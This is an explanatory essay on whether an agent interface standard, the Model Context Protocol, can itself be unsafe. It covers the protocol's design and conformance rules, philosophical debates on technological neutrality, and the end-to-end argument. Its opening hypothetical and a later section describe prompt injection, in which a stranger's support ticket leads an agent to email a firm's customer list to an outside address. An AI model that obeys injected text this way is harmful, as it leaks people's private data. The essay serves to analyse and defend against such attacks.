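# Can an interface standard be unsafe, or only its uses?

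## Interface standards, agent protocols and the question

An interface standard is a published specification of how independently made components connect and exchange things. Such standards specify the shape of wall sockets, for example, and how web browsers request pages from servers. Since late 2024, software companies have adopted new interface standards for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the most widely used of these, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

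Suppose a small firm connects its agent to three services, which read support tickets, look up customer records and send email. Anyone on the internet can submit a ticket, and a stranger submits one asking for the customer list to be sent to an outside address. The agent reads the ticket, fetches the records and emails them to that address. Afterwards, the services' makers point out that the ticket service delivered the ticket as written, the records service answered an agent that had permission to ask, and the email service sent the message it received. All three products followed the standard, but private data still leaked. Is the standard that let the firm combine them this way unsafe, or only the way people used it?

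### Four layers

People arguing over a case like this tend to use one word, such as "MCP", for four things that different parties control. The specification is the text of the standard. An implementation is any product or library that someone builds to follow that text. A deployment is an implementation running in a particular setting, with particular permissions and data. The fourth is the user's choice of what to connect. In the example, the firm chose to give one agent access to public tickets, customer records and outgoing mail.

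Most builders reuse a standard's reference implementation, which is code that the standard's maintainers publish, such as an official software development kit (SDK). The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* lists the specification, the SDKs and the reference servers as separate projects, but it also states that the SDKs handle many of the protocol's details for developers. A builder who installs an SDK may never read the specification, so a default setting in an SDK can spread about as widely as a rule in the specification.

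### What a specification requires

Writers of internet specifications use capitalised words to show how binding each demand is. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet protocols, defined these words in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which a builder may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional. A product conforms if it meets every absolute requirement, so it can ignore a SHOULD and still conform.

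The words MUST, SHOULD and MAY all appear in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current specification. A server that offers tools MUST declare that it does, and its list of tools MAY be empty. There SHOULD always be a person able to refuse a tool call. Because this is only a SHOULD, an application that never asks anyone's permission still conforms on this point. An application that leaves a required label off its web request doesn't conform, and the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject the request. Some of the absolute requirements concern attacks, such as that chapter's rule that servers check which website a request came from. But most of them exist so that programs written by different people can understand each other, and conformance mainly measures that.

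The Model Context Protocol project writes on its official site that hosts, meaning the AI applications, "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The same page gives words like "must" their technical force only in capitals, so this lower-case "must" expresses a duty in ordinary English but is not a requirement for conformance. The project has been making conformance easier to check. According to its notes on the July 2026 revision, a change to the standard can no longer become final until the project's shared test suite includes a matching test.

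Whether a standard is "unsafe" is a question about both safety and security. Safety is freedom from harm, whatever the cause, and security is freedom from harm caused by an adversary. If an agent has two tools called "search" and sends a confidential query to the wrong one, with no attacker involved, that is a failure of safety but not of security. (The chapter on tools covers the risk of such name clashes.) The leaked customer list is a failure of both, since an adversary triggered the leak and it harmed the customers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of research on MCP, also covers security and safety in separate sections.

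### Why builders adopt a shared standard

If 10 AI applications each need to use 100 tools and there is no common standard, every pairing needs its own connector, which makes 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors to write and maintain. With a standard, each application and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110. An eleventh application would need 100 more connectors without the standard, but only one adapter with it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), gives much the same reason for the protocol, saying that each new data source needed a custom implementation, which made connected systems hard to scale.

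The saving means that each builder knows less about what they are connecting. Someone who writes a custom connector knows both systems it joins, while someone who writes an adapter knows only one system and the standard, and has no say in which other tools will be used alongside it. A hundred tools make 161,700 possible sets of three, and nobody is going to test them all.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

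*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers and the two spent some months building it. They took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which had given code editors one common way to support many programming languages. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares MCP to USB-C, the universal plug.

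A host is the AI application that a person uses, such as the Claude Desktop app or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers data or functions to the host, and a tool is one of those functions, such as "query this database". The host creates a client for each server, and each client talks only to its own server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists among its design goals that servers should be extremely easy to build and combine, and that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. The host keeps the conversation and enforces these boundaries.

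A client and server can connect locally or remotely. In a local connection, defined in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text through the server's standard input and output. The server normally runs with the permissions of whoever started it. In a remote connection, the server is already running elsewhere, and the client reaches it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. One remote server can serve many clients.

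Before a user asks for the weather in Seattle, the client requests a list of tools from the weather server. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name (`get_weather`), a description in plain English and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The host typically combines the entries from all its servers into a single list and gives it to the model. When the user asks the question, the model uses the descriptions to choose `get_weather` and fills in "Seattle" as the input.

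The client now sends one HTTP request. Its headers, the labels at the top, give the protocol version (2026-07-28), the method (`tools/call`) and the name of the tool. The body repeats all this in a simple message format called JSON-RPC and adds the argument "Seattle", an identifying number and a list of the optional features the client supports. If the headers and body don't match, the server must refuse the request. Otherwise it runs the function and returns a result with the same identifying number, the type `complete` and a line of text giving the temperature. If the server needs something from the user midway, such as confirmation before deleting files, it returns `input_required` instead, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Once the result is complete, the client passes the text to the model, which writes its reply or picks another tool.

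Before July 2026, a remote Model Context Protocol client had to open a session with the server before it could call anything. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of a busy server can answer it. The same revision tightened the authorization rules and left human approval of tool calls as a recommendation (SHOULD).

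### Why the model is open to prompt injection

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. The text in a customer's name field does not run as code unless a programmer has made a mistake. A language model takes in the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one run of text, and uses all of it to work out its next step. Developers can label who wrote which part and train the model to give those labels weight, but the model may still follow text placed in a tool result, or in other material it reads, as if it were an instruction from the user. This is called prompt injection.

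Such text can enter through MCP in two main ways. The author of a server can put it in a tool's description, which the model reads before calling any tool. Anyone who can write to the material a tool fetches, such as a web page or a support ticket, can put it in a result. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes both routes, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists failure to separate input from instructions as a threat. Conforming clients must distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. This rule helps against a malicious server but does little for the firm with the leaked customer list, whose ticket service was trustworthy and accurately passed on a malicious ticket.

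A host also cannot tell its model to ignore every instruction from a server, because some are meant to be followed. MCP servers can offer prompts, which are reusable templates for working with a model. By November 2026 they could also supply skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announces support for skills as a public beta.

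An injection takes effect when the model decides what to do, and that step lies outside the protocol. The maintainers write in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview that MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs" (large language models). On the official site, they add that the protocol cannot enforce their principles on consent and tool safety. But the text that misleads the model reaches it through the protocol, in a field meant for the model to read. Much of the disagreement about MCP is over whether the model's decision or the protocol's delivery of the text should count for more.

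### Adoption, governance and a sister protocol

Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's SDKs in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025, and 5 billion since launch. Downloads overstate the number of people involved, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but figures for actual use have also risen. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day. The NSA was already calling MCP the de facto standard in May.

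Anthropic no longer runs the protocol. In December 2025 it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which looks after many shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical direction and take proposals from the public. Soria Parra and Delimarsky are the lead maintainers, and Caitie McCaffrey, an engineer at Microsoft, is one of the core maintainers. So this standard has identifiable "writers" who can change it, though slowly. McCaffrey (2026) explains in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that the maintainers must now wait at least twelve months after formally advising against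 a feature before they remove it. Under that ordinary procedure, a feature that turned out to be hazardous would stay available for a year or more.

MCP connects an agent to tools, and a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to each other. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do, and other agents, perhaps from other companies, can send it tasks and receive the results without seeing how it works inside. A travel-booking agent might use MCP to search a flight database and A2A to ask a hotel chain's agent for a room.

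### Two answers

One answer to the firm's question is that a standard only describes how things connect, so it can never be at fault, though products, deployments and people can. This answer applies the neutrality thesis from philosophy, the claim that artifacts cannot embody moral values, to standards. The rival answer is that a standard can itself be unsafe, because people design it for a purpose and it makes some actions easy and others hard (its affordances, in design terms).

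## The case that only uses can be unsafe

People who say that a standard can't be at fault usually rely on one of two arguments, which they often treat as one. The first is the neutrality thesis from philosophy, which holds that artifacts are neutral and that only people and their actions can be judged. The second comes from network engineering, and holds that some checks work properly only in the programs at the two ends of a connection, so a standard for what lies between them should leave those checks out. Someone can accept either argument without the other. An engineer, for example, can want simple standards and still think that some standards are bad.

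### Pitt's argument

Many people think technology is neutral, but few philosophers have tried to prove it. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, cites Noam Chomsky's remark that a hammer doesn't care whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, made the main attempt at a proof in his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill".

Pitt already held this view in *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), a reply to the claim, made in a book, that the contraceptive pill had norms built into it because it gave women control over when to have children. Pitt replied that a Catholic researcher developed the pill to regularise the cycles of women who were struggling to conceive, so that they could have more children. If the pill carried norms from its origin, they would not be the ones claimed in the book. Pitt concluded that the norms belong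 to the people who decide what to make and how to use it.

In the 2014 essay, Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), lays out the argument that follows in three steps:

1. An artifact embodies values, in any sense that matters, only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifact.
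2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second step with a famous case. In 1980, the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Other scholars dispute the story, but Pitt does not contest it and imagines the blueprint of one overpass. "Please point to the place where we see the value," Pitt writes. The drawing gives the clearance as a number, just as it does the depth of the roadbed, which nobody calls racist. Someone could make the same demand of a specification. The SHOULD in the Model Context Protocol's rule on human approval looks just like the SHOULD in a rule about formatting.

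Pitt also thinks that if values could get into artifacts, there would be too many to single one out. The football stadium at Virginia Tech means prestige to the university's president and a possible career to the players, and some people think a university shouldn't have one. It would presumably be even harder to single out one value in a standard that dozens of companies have argued over.

Pitt makes a concession with the word "trivial" in the conclusion. Miller illustrates it with engineers who can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or by a cheaper new one. Before they choose the new method, they have to decide how sure they need to be that it is safe, which means weighing money against lives. Pitt accepts that the finished ceiling reflects this decision, but considers the point trivial because all human decisions involve values in the same way, so it isn't specific to ceilings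 or to technology.

### Whether the premises hold

Miller rejects the first premise because something can exist even if people cannot detect it. A blind fan of archery may care a great deal about excellence in the sport and still be unable to recognise an excellent archer. Miller adds that values in objects often work because nobody notices them. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by don't notice them.

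Heyndels also thinks Pitt is wrong, but rejects both examples. Sight is only one way to find things out. The fan could listen to how the archer talks about shooting, or feel how steadily the archer draws the bow. One person may also be able to detect what another can't. A programmer could tell from the source code of X, formerly Twitter, whether it boosts its owner's posts, but someone who can't program could not. To refute the premise, Miller would need a value that nobody could identify. The bench bars don't qualify, because people work out what they are for. Heyndels neither rejects nor endorses the premise, since Pitt never says who has to be able to identify the value.

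Heyndels seems right about this, and it matters for standards. The small firm that lost its customer list could have read the whole specification without noticing a problem, while a security engineer might have seen the danger at once.

Against the second premise, Miller answers the blueprint challenge by pointing out that blueprints sometimes do state values. The design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Heyndels doubts that this would persuade Pitt, who can reply that words on paper mean something only to the people who read them. Heyndels rejects the premise for a different reason. People build a bridge for a purpose, which Pitt ignores when he asks what colour values are and how much they weigh, as if the bridge were a heap of stone. Purposes leave evidence, and the scholars who disagree about Moses are arguing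 about how good the evidence is for what he intended.

A specification is an awkward case for Pitt because it consists of words, often including a statement of its own aims, such as the Model Context Protocol's goal of making servers easy to build. Pitt could answer that this is the maintainers' aim, written down. The dispute would then be about whose aim the text expresses, and very little about safety depends on that.

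Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, object to an earlier step in Pitt's argument, his definition of a value as something that motivates action. They argue that only states of mind motivate action, and bridges don't have states of mind, so the definition rules out artifacts having values from the start. Pitt himself warns against winning by default in this way. They also think the stadium example confuses what an artifact is for with what people want from it. A chair is still for sitting on when someone throws it in a fight, or pulls it out for a dinner companion as a form of flirting.

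Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artifacts last. People can change their minds about a decision, and a society can turn against the attitudes behind it, but an overpass stays as low as it was. If the Moses story is true, his bridges kept blocking buses long after segregation stopped being respectable. Software can be just as hard to change. Miller cites a 2016 US government report, which found that 1970s computers with 8-inch floppy disks were still helping to control the country's nuclear weapons. Organisations put off replacing such systems because the people who understood them have left. A widely adopted standard is harder to replace than an overpass or a single system, since thousands of builders who have never met would have to change their products at about the same time.

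### Weaker kinds of neutrality

Pitt writes that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values". Heyndels points out that the word "cannot" makes the neutrality thesis a claim about every possible artifact, so one possible counterexample refutes it, even if it isn't real. The logic therefore doesn't depend on what Moses actually did. Heyndels thinks there are real counterexamples anyway, such as the gas chambers of the Nazi camps, which were designed and used for murder.

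This makes the thesis easy to refute, but showing that some artifacts embody values doesn't show that the Model Context Protocol does. Someone defending a particular standard can give up the general thesis and argue that this standard is more like Chomsky's hammer.

Defenders of the thesis can also retreat to weaker versions. Heyndels describes one in which artifacts embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out, and doubts that anyone could make sense of adding up values this way. Costa and Andrade note that Pitt puts more effort into defending another weak version than the strong one. In Pitt's weak version, artifacts may embody human values, but so many that saying so is uninformative.

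In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) defend the version of this case that is hardest to refute. They were responding to the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that people and artifacts share moral agency. The view they call the Strong Neutrality Thesis says that artifacts are never moral agents, are never morally responsible for their effects, and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. Peterson and Spahn accept the first two claims but reject the third. In their example, a terrorist presses a button to set off an atomic bomb in a suitcase. If the bomb is there, ten million people die, and if the suitcase is empty, nothing happens. The terrorist's intention is the same in both cases and only the artifact differs, yet anyone who gives consequences any weight has to judge the two acts differently.

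Most people can accept this weak neutrality, since few would hold a wall socket responsible for harm. But it gives up most of what the slogan about uses was meant to establish. If the contents of a suitcase can change what it means to press a button, the contents of a standard can change what it means for a firm to connect three services.

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers argue that artifacts are morally relevant because they change what people can do, and that one situation can be morally better than another because of the options it contains. Peterson and Spahn reply that only individual actions can be right or wrong. If engineers invent a source of clean energy that nobody will ever use, they say, the invention has made nothing better. By the same reasoning, a standard could not be morally bad just because of the options it offers. But they add that creating a set of options is itself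 an action, and that people can deserve praise for it. If so, people can presumably deserve blame for it too, and the decision to publish a standard can be judged morally even if the standard itself can't be.

Pitt's own position has a similar implication. In *Ethical Colonialism*, Pitt locates values in decisions about designing and manufacturing things as well as using them. The neutrality thesis therefore clears the standard itself of blame without shifting that blame to its users. A reader who accepts Pitt's whole argument can still hold the standard's writers to account for what they decided.

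Each side accuses the other of helping people dodge responsibility. Pitt suspects that people who blame machines are making excuses for themselves. Miller answers that arms dealers make excuses by calling their weapons neutral tools, and that Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as a technical man with no concern for politics. Heyndels thinks artifacts can embody values but still says that humans are the ones to hold responsible. Everyone in this debate wants someone held responsible, but they disagree about whether calling tools neutral makes designers more careful or less, and none of them offers much data on how designers behave.

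### Whether "unsafe" needs a value at all

Ordinary usage suggests that we can call something unsafe without crediting it with a value, contrary to the assumption in the debate so far. A frayed rope is unsafe to climb on, but nobody designed the fraying or approves of it, and the rope has no aims. "Unsafe" here just means that a person who climbs on the rope is too likely to fall. A tester could confirm the weakness by hanging weights on the rope until it snapped, which ought to satisfy Pitt's demand for something people can find in the object itself.

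Costa and Andrade come close to this view. They argue that people can judge an artifact by its purpose, workings and effects without first deciding whether it embodies values. One of their examples is facial recognition software that performs worse on Black and Hispanic faces than on white ones, which is a fault in the software even if its programmers were not prejudiced.

A defender of neutrality can reply that the frayed rope is fine for tying up newspapers, so the danger lies in the climbing. Nothing is unsafe except in some use. Miller grants the same about values, using the example of a gun floating in outer space, which is neutral because there is nobody for it to matter to. But if two equally skilled climbers are on the same cliff, one with a sound rope and one with a frayed rope, they are putting their ropes to the same use at different risk, so the difference has to be in the ropes.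 Peterson and Spahn's example of two suitcases works the same way.

Values do affect how much risk people consider too much. If a type of rope fails once in a million climbs, one climber will call it unsafe and another will be happy to use it. That judgment belongs to the climbers, as Pitt would insist, but it doesn't change the failure rate.

The comparison between ropes and standards is weak because a rope holds the climber's weight, whereas a specification is a text and never touches anyone. A closer match is a climbing manual that teaches a knot which slips under load. The paper is harmless, and an experienced reader may know a better knot, but climbers who follow the manual faithfully will fall. A publisher who heard about this ought to correct the page instead of replying that a book can't physically harm anyone. Whether a text like this is unsafe depends on what its readers go on to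 make and do, which people can investigate without first settling whether texts can hold values.

### The end-to-end argument

The engineering argument has had more influence on people who write standards. Saltzer, Reed and Clark named it in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a 1981 conference paper that they revised for a journal in 1984, though engineers had already been using versions of it for years. Some jobs can be done completely and correctly only with knowledge held by the applications at the ends of a connection. According to the argument, the network should leave those jobs to the applications, or at most do part of the work to speed things up.

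The main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. A program on A reads the file from A's disk and passes it to the network, which splits it into packets and carries them to B. A program on B collects the packets and writes the file to B's disk. Things can go wrong at every stage. A disk may misread the file, software may garble it while copying, a processor may make a transient error, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash partway through.

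Even if the network is perfectly reliable, the transfer program still has to check the result, because errors can occur at other stages. It can use a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. After B has written the file, it reads the copy back from disk, calculates the checksum and sends it to A. The transfer is complete if this matches the original's checksum, and otherwise they start again. This check catches errors from every stage, including the network's, so making the network perfect doesn't make the final copy any more accurate.

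Saltzer and colleagues saw programmers at MIT rely on a network to protect their data. The network checked each packet as it travelled between gateways, the machines that linked local networks together, so the programmers assumed it was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. Many of an operating system's source files went through that gateway repeatedly, and the swaps corrupted some of them. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

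Checks in the middle of the network can still be worth having for speed. Suppose a network loses one packet in every hundred, and the only remedy is to send the whole file again. The chance that *n* packets all arrive is 0.99 to the power *n*. A file of 100 packets gets through about 37% of the time, so it takes about three tries on average. A file of 1,000 packets would take about 23,000 tries. If the network resends lost packets as it goes, a lost packet no longer forces the whole file to be sent again. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat reliability in the network as a trade-off between effort and performance, and leave correctness to the ends.

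Much the same reasoning applies to other network functions. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, sent back a receipt whenever it delivered a message, but the receipt was of little use to applications. They needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message, which only the program at the far end could provide. Similarly, if the network encrypts the data, applications have to rely on it to keep the keys secure, the data is readable again once it reaches the destination machine, and the receiving program still has to check who sent it.

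This view understandably appeals to designers of agent protocols. Preventing the customer list leak required knowing that customer records shouldn't go to an outside address. The firm knew this, but a message format can't tell a customer list from a newsletter, and a rule strict enough to stop the leak might also stop another company from emailing its own accountant. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say the protocol cannot enforce their principles on consent and tool safety, which fits this view. Saltzer and colleagues also warn that putting a function in a shared layer still burdens applications that don't need it. So there is a good case for keeping a standard simple and doing the safety checks in the products that have the relevant information.

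The end-to-end argument is about where a check should happen, so a standard can still address safety by requiring checks at the ends. For example, a file transfer standard could include rules that the receiver MUST read the file back and that the sender MUST NOT report success until the checksums match. These rules would not make the network more complex. A protocol that connects applications to tools is mostly a set of rules for the programs at the ends, so its writers can include many such requirements. The faulty gateway also suggests that a standard should at least state what it does not protect builders from.

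The argument also assumes that the endpoints can and will do their job. The file-transfer programs on A and B are both meant to produce an accurate copy, and the threats are bad disks and stray errors. An agent is a less dependable endpoint, because an attacker's text can mislead the model that makes its decisions. Saltzer and colleagues briefly consider a user or program that deliberately sends out information it should keep private. For that case, they allow that the network might encrypt all traffic automatically, as "one more firewall". They describe this as a separate requirement from the application's own encryption, and say that neither mechanism can fully meet both. The leaked customer list is closer to this case than to the file transfer. Encryption would not have helped the firm, since its agent sent the list to the attacker in an ordinary email, but it is still true that when an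 endpoint may be working against its owner, a safeguard outside it can provide protection that the endpoint can't.

It can also be hard to say where the ends are. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and show that its implications depend on the application. In a live phone call, a network that delays the conversation to resend damaged packets does more harm than good, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. The listener to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than delay. With an agent, the end might be the host application, the model or the person who is supposed to approve each action. The customers whose details leaked were at neither end and could not have protected themselves with any check of their own.

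### What the internet's standards body asks of itself

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has long experience of simple protocols and the trouble they can cause, and its rules do not leave security to the endpoints alone. It publishes its standards in numbered documents called RFCs. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains that every RFC must have a section on security, both to make its authors think about security during design and to inform readers of the problems. *RFC Key Words* (Bradner, 1997), which defines MUST and SHOULD, asks authors to spell out what happens to security when a builder disregards one of these words, because most builders will not have had the benefit of the discussions that produced the specification.

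The IETF also requires more than explanation. Schiller (2002), in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, records a consensus that the organisation's standard protocols MUST use appropriately strong security mechanisms. Engineers call this mandatory-to-implement security, meaning that builders have to include the mechanism but users can choose whether to switch it on. The rule is consistent with the end-to-end argument. According to Digital Watch's summary of Schiller's document, *RFC 3365* (2002), security has to be implemented end to end, and the IETF's role is to ensure that its protocols include the features needed for that.

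These rules are limited because an author can fill a compulsory section with vague warnings, and a security feature protects nobody if everyone leaves it off. The rules also apply only to the IETF's own documents, and the Model Context Protocol is not one of them. But they show that standards writers can treat a missing safeguard as a defect in the standard without any theory about whether protocols have values.

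The IETF later moved closer to the philosophers' question. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, it published RFC 7258, which classes mass surveillance of the internet as an attack, whatever the motive, and says that protocol designers should make it harder where they can. Three years later, Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath wrote RFC 8280 for the IETF's sister research organisation. They reviewed the debate over whether protocols are politically neutral and drew up questions to help designers consider a protocol's effects on rights such as privacy and free expression. The questions are advisory, so a protocol can become a standard even if its designers don't answer them.

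Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei replied in *Requiem for a Dream* (2019) that this programme expects far too much of protocol design, because struggles over rights depend mainly on how people use and govern the internet. Their argument is strong where governments or companies would cause much the same harm under any protocol, but weaker where the harm happens in the exchange that the protocol defines. For example, protocol designers can't stop a government from jailing a blogger, but they do decide whether the blogger's password has to cross the network in a form that anyone along the way can read.

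## The case that artifacts carry purposes and invite actions

A protocol that sends passwords in readable form keeps exposing them long after its designers have moved on. Philosophers who reject the neutrality thesis think a design decision like this can make the artifact itself good or bad, as well as the people who made it or use it. They disagree about whether this depends on what the designers were trying to achieve, what the artifact's parts are for, or what it makes easy.

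Every argument that an artifact can itself be good or bad faces the objection that only people and their actions can be judged. In *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, a 2014 collection that includes Pitt's essay, Kroes and Verbeek point out that on this traditional view it is a category mistake to call a gun either bad or neutral. One response is to treat artifacts as agents of some kind. A less radical response is that an artifact can carry a value without being an agent, because people make artifacts for particular ends.

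### What the designers made it for

In *Can technology embody values?*, a chapter of the same book, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) take the less radical route. They set two conditions for an artifact to embody a value. Its designers must have given it certain properties to serve that value, and those properties must be able to serve the value when people use the artifact in suitable circumstances.

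Their main example is a sea dike. Engineers design dikes to keep people safe from floods, and the law sets safety requirements for them. It is hard to describe what a dike does without mentioning safety, so the dike embodies safety. Cutting bread with a kitchen knife may help keep someone healthy, but cutting is distinct from health, and knife makers don't usually design for health. A knife therefore doesn't embody health, and by the same reasoning it doesn't embody murder.

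The value has to come from the artifact's designed properties because people value objects for many other reasons. A collector prizes a stamp because few copies survive, and someone may treasure a ring because their mother wore it. Someone who has promised to give a friend a vase has a reason to protect it, but that reason comes from the promise.

The designers' intentions still matter, since without them a dike would be a long heap of earth. Kroes and van de Poel therefore call the value "extrinsic", because it depends partly on something outside the object, and "final", because people have reason to care about it for its own sake. On their account, the setting in which someone uses the artifact doesn't determine which value it embodies. A speed bump embodies road safety even if someone installs it on a racetrack to make the driving harder, though it doesn't serve that value there.

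This distinguishes three values: the one the designers intended, the one the artifact embodies, and the one people realise by using it. The makers of a pacemaker that tends to kill patients may have intended to save lives, but the device doesn't embody that value. A well-built dike embodies safety even if the town fails to maintain it and is flooded.

A sceptic could say that this is a roundabout way of judging designers. Tollon (2021) argues in *Artifacts and affordances* that if intentions decide the matter, the values seem to be in the designers' heads. But the pacemaker example suggests that we can judge a device separately from its designers' intentions. Even if two teams have equally good intentions, patients have reason to cherish only the pacemaker that works, not the one that kills.

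Tollon also takes up two more serious objections from the philosopher Michael Klenk. The first is that nobody could reliably know what an artifact's value is. A designer may have chosen wood because it was cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and we can't tell which from the finished object. Design documents help, but an engineer might copy someone else's product exactly, for a different purpose, and document that purpose too. The two objects would then be identical but have different recorded intentions, and it is unclear whose should count. Standards often have a public record, but a committee of rival companies may have had no single intention to record.

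Klenk's second objection is that an artifact's value could never change, because nobody can alter the history of how the artifact came about. The value could only disappear, if the artifact stopped being able to serve it. But people find new purposes for old things, such as using portable cassette players to spread religious sermons. Van de Poel has since answered that users who work out a new use for an artifact and teach it to others have in effect redesigned it. This allows values to change, but it makes them depend on the instructions that circulate with an artifact as well as on the artifact itself.

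### Features with no innocent explanation

Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if it has a function that is itself good or bad, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

The clearest case is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which Miller takes from a study by the philosopher Eric Katz. Ordinary crematoria keep each person's ashes apart so that the family can bury them. The camp furnaces had extra chambers to speed up cremation, had no ornament, and mixed the ashes of different people. An investigator who found one without any documents could infer much about its purpose, because it is hard to think of another reason to build a furnace that way.

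The weak point is the phrase "reasonable justification", since a manufacturer can nearly always suggest one. A city could say that the bars on its benches are armrests that help older people stand up. Miller could reply that the justification has to be reasonable, and that people can test it. It fails if the bars are too low to lean on, or if the city fits them only where homeless people sleep. But if the justification is good, the principle doesn't apply.

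Miller intends the principle to identify only some cases. Makers of early colour film chose pigments that captured light skin well and made dark skin look flat, and photo laboratories calibrated their colours against a picture of a white woman. Miller thinks this may reveal racist assumptions about who the customers were, but accepts that it doesn't meet the three conditions. An artifact that fails these conditions may therefore still embody a bad value. This limits what the principle can show about interface standards, because most of their features have at least one respectable justification, which is that they help products work together.

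### The Long Island bridges

Winner based the story of Moses and the low overpasses on evidence in Robert Caro's biography of Moses. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged this evidence, pointing out that the parkways were closed to buses and other commercial vehicles anyway, so the low bridges were not needed to keep them out. In a reply published the same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper counted the bridges among the "urban legends" of their title. It is doubtful whether Moses had a racist motive for the height, and separately whether the height actually stopped people without cars from reaching the beaches.

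Kroes and van de Poel accept Winner's version for the sake of argument. They say that excluding Black New Yorkers was an intended side effect of the overpasses, whose function is to carry one road over another. The bridges would still embody racism, because Moses designed them to exclude people and they could do so. The two doubts affect this conclusion differently. If Moses had the motive but the bridges couldn't keep anyone away, only Moses would deserve condemnation. If the bridges kept people away but were low for an innocent reason, they would not embody racism on this account, however much harm they did.

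Pitt also suggests that bus makers might have seen an opportunity and started selling lower buses, which would have carried people to the beach after all. Miller leaves open whether the bridges would then still embody racist values.

### Harmful functions that nobody intended

Heyndels compares finding out an artifact's purpose to working out what a heart is for, and thinks the same evidence can reveal the artifact's values. In the standard case, an artifact embodies a value if the function its designers intended is morally good or bad, and most of its later uses deserve the same judgment. Because later use is part of the condition, Heyndels can answer Klenk's objection about change. If people come to use an artifact mainly for something much better or worse than its designers intended, its value can change too. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but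 that use helps explain why it continued to exist.

Heyndels also counts as a function anything that an artifact contributes to the workings of a larger system, even if nobody intended it. In 2009, users showed that a Hewlett-Packard camera followed a white woman's face as she moved but not a Black man's. Even if the company did not intend this, Heyndels argues that such technology goes against fairness because it helps to sustain social inequality. Its designers may be to blame for not knowing about such effects, he argues, especially when they make something new that many people will use.

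But almost everything contributes to almost everything else. Heyndels admits that the water bottle on someone's desk contributes to their sports club, their company and the global economy. If all of these contributions gave the bottle values, it would have far too many. Heyndels therefore concentrates on harmful contributions that researchers can demonstrate with good data, after considering other explanations. This rules out guesswork but sets no minimum size for a contribution, even though nobody would call the bottle unjust for contributing very slightly to some injustice.

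### What an artifact makes easy

Klenk's own account leaves out the designers' intentions. It uses the idea of an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers a creature. As Tollon explains, a desk may afford writing to an adult and shelter to an animal. An affordance therefore depends on the user and the setting as well as the object.

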